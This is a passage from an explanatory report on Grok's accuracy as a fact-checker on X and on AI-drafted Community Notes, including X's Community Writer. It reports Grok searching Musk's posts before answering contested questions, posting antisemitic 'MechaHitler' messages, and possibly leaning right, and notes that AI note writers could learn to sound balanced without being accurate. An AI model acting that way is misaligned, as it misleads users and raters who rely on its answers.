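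Politicians and influencers, including Senator Ted Cruz, then accused MSNBC of lying. Cruz later deleted his post. Grok gave the right date two days later. A reverse image search would have found no copies of the footage from before October 2025, and real footage of the 2017 march shows trees with visibly different foliage.

Full Fact, a British charity, tested such cases more systematically. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok 4, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before publishing their own article and again afterwards. Asking before publication tests chatbots when there may be no published fact check to look up, which the experiments by He, Horne and Nevo largely left out.

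In August 2026 Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months. By a count of its published list, Grok was involved in 26 of them, 23 before Full Fact's article came out and 3 after. Twenty of the 23 concerned images or video. Grok identified an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire as a real image of an arson attack in London, and a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

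Publishing a fact check often improved Grok's answers. Grok corrected itself about the ambulances and cited Full Fact's article, but it continued to accept a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In another case, it withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the list cannot be turned into an error rate. It also used the API and supplied links to posts instead of the image or video files, which OpenAI said was important for interpreting the results. The bot on X might have done better or worse, though the API versions were more accurate in the comparison by Renault and colleagues. X did not respond to Full Fact's request for comment.

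Full Fact's cases are also not typical of what people ask Grok. In Wack and Warren's data, only about 5% of the requests Grok answered were mainly about whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% concerned a stated fact. Chatbots seem to do better on stated facts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put 22 mostly civic questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found many reliable answers, along with some outdated ones.

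In mid-July, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true. On average, the six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

Grok did worse in a study by Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots' answers about the news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in 43% of Grok's answers, 41% of Claude's, 25% of Gemini's and 9% of ChatGPT's. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), which reported the study in May, puts Grok's figure at nearly 52% for elections. An error could be a wrong date or number in an otherwise sound answer, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often Grok's verdict on a claim is wrong.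 They do suggest that the details in Grok's answers need more checking than those in ChatGPT's.

### Musk's influence over the answers

Elon Musk, who owns Grok, is also one of the most prominent political voices on X, and there is direct evidence that his views have affected what Grok does. In July 2025, the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok searched X for Musk's posts before answering some contested questions. When asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for his posts containing words such as "Israel" and "Gaza". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports the finding and adds that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins saw the same behaviour.

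That month Grok also posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated instructions that had told the bot not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to mimic the tone of users' posts. When a user complained around the same time that Grok accepted that human activity drives climate change, Musk replied that he was trying to make the bot less left-wing but that it went too easily to the other extreme.

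Willison's example was a request for an opinion, so it doesn't show that Grok looks up Musk's views when someone asks whether a post is true. Grok's verdicts in 2025 did not simply favour Musk's side. Renault and colleagues found that Grok more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So did Perplexity, which Musk does not control, and earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters found the same pattern. In March 2026, Mantzarlis observed that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged.

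Grok could still have a smaller bias. It might rate Republican posts inaccurate more often than Democratic ones and still be more lenient towards Republican posts than a fact-checker would be. Detecting this would require comparing Grok with fact-checkers on the same posts, separately for each party, and a sample of 100 or 188 posts is too small to do that well. Forum AI's study gives some reason to suspect such a bias. The Star reports that where the study found bias in the chatbots' answers, Grok's mostly leaned right and the other three chatbots' leaned left.

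Accuracy figures from 2025 also may not hold if xAI later interferes with Grok. The company can rewrite the bot's instructions at any time, and the change affects everyone who tags it.

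## Should AI replace Community Notes and professional fact-checkers?

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes, the volunteer programme on X. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented notes as an alternative to professional checks. Mantzarlis, the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network, disagreed in an article for Indicator later that year. He also warned that AI might speed up a decline in X's programme.

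AI can answer users directly, as Grok does, with nobody reviewing the answer before it appears, or it can draft notes for people to rate. X has allowed AI-drafted notes since September 2025 through automated accounts called AI note writers. In February 2026 it added a variant called Collaborative Notes. When a user requests a note, Grok drafts one and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

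### How the bridging algorithm selects notes

Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the bridging algorithm turns these ratings into 1, 0.5 or 0. It then looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings under this equation:

predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*

Here *m* is a baseline common to all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The algorithm infers viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without being given anyone's politics (Purnell, 2026, *AI Writers on Community Notes*). The term *v* × *s* accounts for the part of a rating that comes from the rater and the note being on the same side. What remains, *h*, is the note's helpfulness score, and the note becomes visible to everyone if *h* reaches about 0.40.

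This differs from a vote, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 raters on the left give a note an average of 0.9 and 10 on the right give it 0.1, for a simple average of 0.82. With a baseline of 0.3, and viewpoints of +1 for the left and −1 for the right, the algorithm calculates a slant of 0.4 and a helpfulness score of only 0.2, so the note stays hidden. A note that averages 0.8 on both sides has no slant and a helpfulness score of 0.5, so it appears, even though its simple average is slightly lower.

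The algorithm also gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of X's Community Notes team, puts the effective minimum for display at ten ratings. Most notes never get a verdict. In Purnell's data, 79.5% of human-written notes were still waiting for more ratings or for support from raters on the other side.

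### Is Grok displacing volunteers?

If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, X loses corrections that everyone can see and gains answers that few people besides the asker see. The most direct evidence that this has happened comes from a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which Indicator described in January 2026. They used Community Notes activity in the three months before Grok arrived on X to project activity for the next three months, then compared the projection with the actual figures. Note requests, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly. Indicator reports that Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect chatbots are a substitute for notes but say they have no evidence of a causal effect.

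The three-month baseline is short and included a presidential inauguration, which may have raised activity. The programme was also losing people before Grok launched. Indicator reported that 63% of authors who joined in the first half of 2023 were still active six months after their first note, and that this share fell steadily to 44% for those who joined in the second half of 2024. A projection can allow for a steady decline but not for one that was already accelerating.

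Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok and Community Notes mostly run in parallel. Of 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about in spring 2025, only 4.9% received any note. Among posts where someone asked whether a claim was true, 10.0% received a note, but only 2.2% received a helpful one. The median helpful note appeared 21 hours after the post, and in 85.7% of cases someone had asked Grok before the note appeared. Posts with more Grok requests were no more or less likely to get a helpful note.

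Grok could still be displacing Community Notes despite that last result. A volunteer who gives up on Community Notes because Grok is easier will write fewer notes on all posts, and a comparison between posts can't detect this. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether Grok affects corrections.

Purnell found that people wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no downward trend. The lowest figure is for March, but it covers only the first 23 days, and the full month would have reached about 73,000 at the same pace. Because the series starts six months after Grok's launch, it can't show whether Grok had already reduced the number. It is better evidence about AI note writers, which had not driven people away by March, when AI still wrote only 12.7% of notes.

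### How AI-written notes perform

Purnell's study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts and 392,451 from people over those seven months.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to all users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Shown, political topics only | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |
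| Unhelpful ratings that said "note not needed" | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Unhelpful ratings that said "incorrect" | 31.9% | 31.6% |

The AI writers were good at writing neutral, well-sourced prose but worse at recognizing when a post didn't need a note. For example, one responded to a joke post by correctly identifying where a meme character came from.

These averages aren't directly comparable. AI writers work from lists of posts that X compiles from users' requests, while people can write about any post. An AI account must also pass quality checks before it can publish, whereas the human average includes many beginners.

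Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison between 1,614 notes their AI system wrote over three months and 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X's helpfulness scores showed no significant difference (0.25 for the AI notes and 0.24 for the human ones). However, the AI notes had usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored significantly higher (0.21 against 0.18). On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes.

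That is a real but modest advantage, and both averages are far below the 0.40 a note needs to be shown. People who rate every note on a post may also be unusually diligent.

A high helpfulness score shows that people who usually disagree liked a note, not that the note is accurate. Purnell assumes that a rating takes about a minute and a half, which is too short to redo the research. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined. Purnell, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all judge AI notes by their ratings, and an AI writer could learn to sound balanced and well sourced without being right more often.

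Ratings also don't measure what readers believe after seeing a note. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but that figure measures sharing rather than belief.

### X now writes most of the visible notes

AI's share of visible Community Notes has grown quickly. In late 2025, the Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers.

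X itself runs the most productive AI note writers. Miller and colleagues describe its system, the Community Writer, which produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones in June 2026. *Briefing*, an October 2026 article by DiResta, Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman for Indicator, reports that the system's six accounts wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September and more than 90% of all notes by AI writers.

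The Community Writer starts from posts where users have requested a note or asked Grok whether something is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, one of which X trained on notes that raters had found helpful, then search the web and X and write drafts. Other models discard drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to succeed. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

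In June the Community Writer produced drafts about 240,000 times, submitted about 40,000 notes and had about 3,600 rated helpful, according to totals calculated here from the paper's figures. About 9% of its submitted notes were therefore rated helpful, half the rate Purnell found for the earlier AI writers. DiResta says its success rate is similar to that of other leading AI accounts and worse than that of some of the most prolific human writers. Its large share of visible notes is thus due in large part to the number it submits.

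Miller and colleagues point out that the Community Writer has the same quotas, data access and scoring rules as any other AI writer, and that X has published its code. DiResta replies that X still has advantages because it can use Grok and search its own platform for free, while outsiders have to pay. She runs an AI note writer herself, so she knows those costs first-hand but also competes with X's accounts.

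Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between early September 2025, just before AI writers joined, and September 2026. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the change, there were therefore about 186 a year later. Based on DiResta's 55% figure, X's accounts wrote about 102 of those and everyone else about 84. Some of the 84 came from other AI accounts, so people were writing at least 16% fewer helpful notes than before. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different dates. It also can't show how much of the fall was due to AI, since the programme was already shrinking.

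AI could be causing some of it. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a person. Miller and colleagues count these as extra coverage, but some volunteers may have seen an AI note and decided not to write their own. AI notes also compete with volunteers' notes for ratings, and getting a note published encourages volunteers to write more. Mantzarlis and two co-authors compared volunteers whose first note scored just above the 0.40 needed for publication with those whose first note scored just below it, and Indicator reports that publication made people 5% more likely to write again. But the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings in June, so they took less of the raters' time than their share of notes would suggest.

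### Speed, legitimacy and original reporting

The best argument for direct AI answers is that most people with a question get nothing from Community Notes. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in early 2026. No one had written a note on 84.4% of them, and only 3.3% displayed one. When a note did appear, it came a median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, which usually replies in about a minute.

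AI drafting has done little to shorten the wait for raters' verdicts. In Purnell's data, the median AI note got a verdict 6.0 hours after it was written, compared with 6.3 hours for the median human note.

Grok can also confirm that a post is true, while X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a post in Wack and Warren's sample was not misleading, but none could appear. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than the critical ones (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). AI note writers can't even submit such notes. This gap is serious because confirmations helped readers so much in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. X could close it by changing its rules, and says it plans to.

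But a fast answer is less useful if it is wrong, and Grok's errors on new rumours reach people without review. A Community Note at least needs raters to agree that it is helpful before it is displayed, and everyone who sees the post can then read it.

That agreement is the main attraction of letting AI draft notes and people decide which ones appear. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that this can deliver notes faster while keeping the public's trust. Several of them work on Community Notes at X, including Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product. Coleman told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number on display. That number also depends on how many notes X's own accounts submit, so the higher success rate of AI notes on political topics is stronger evidence for his claim.

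Human raters can still veto X's notes, which is an important safeguard. But they can only judge notes that have been drafted, and X now influences which posts get a draft, which sources it cites and how it is worded. Notes have also become a less independent check on Grok. Grok used one to debunk the fake airport video, but if a version of Grok writes the note, only the raters can keep an error in it from being repeated in Grok's answers.

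Requiring consensus can also keep accurate notes hidden. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The supposed evidence was screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while it was updating its totals. Musk helped spread the claim, and fact-checkers quickly debunked it. Both people and AI accounts proposed notes, but none got enough support to appear. Professional fact-checkers can publish without waiting for partisans to agree.

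Reporters and fact-checkers can also find out things nobody has published yet. DiResta's bot often can't open state and local government websites, because many block automated visitors. When a rumour is about something that has just happened, the bot has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to ask the officials involved. Purnell found that AI notes frequently cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, and also drew on AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Reuters accounted for 3.6% of their links and Snopes for 1.8%, behind X at 8.0% and Wikipedia at 5.7%. These shares understate the reliance on journalists, since posts on X and Wikipedia articles often repeat what reporters found.

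Fact-checkers mostly want to keep AI, Community Notes and professional fact-checking. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews with 29 fact-checkers from IFCN member organisations. Many already use AI for tasks such as transcription and searching for earlier checks, and they saw a role for it in drafting notes under human supervision. One called the idea that notes replace fact-checkers "terrible thinking", and said that notes work well for small, uncontentious claims but poorly for hard ones. The interviewees have an interest in their profession surviving, but the Pratt case and DiResta's trouble with official sources support their view.

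AI could help to fill gaps in the work of professional fact-checkers, who are slow and rarely confirm true claims. In data from 39 organisations that Wack and Warren analysed, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts "true". Other newsrooms could similarly use the questions people publicly ask Grok to find claims that people doubt and nobody has checked.

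*Fact-checking at a crossroads* proposes that AI sort flagged posts and help with drafts, volunteers add quick context to simple claims, and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. This approach is untested, and the sorting would be hard because an AI system would have to recognise which claims it can't assess reliably. The approach would also need money. The paper recommends that platforms help fund fact-checkers, but Meta has ended its partnerships with them in the United States.
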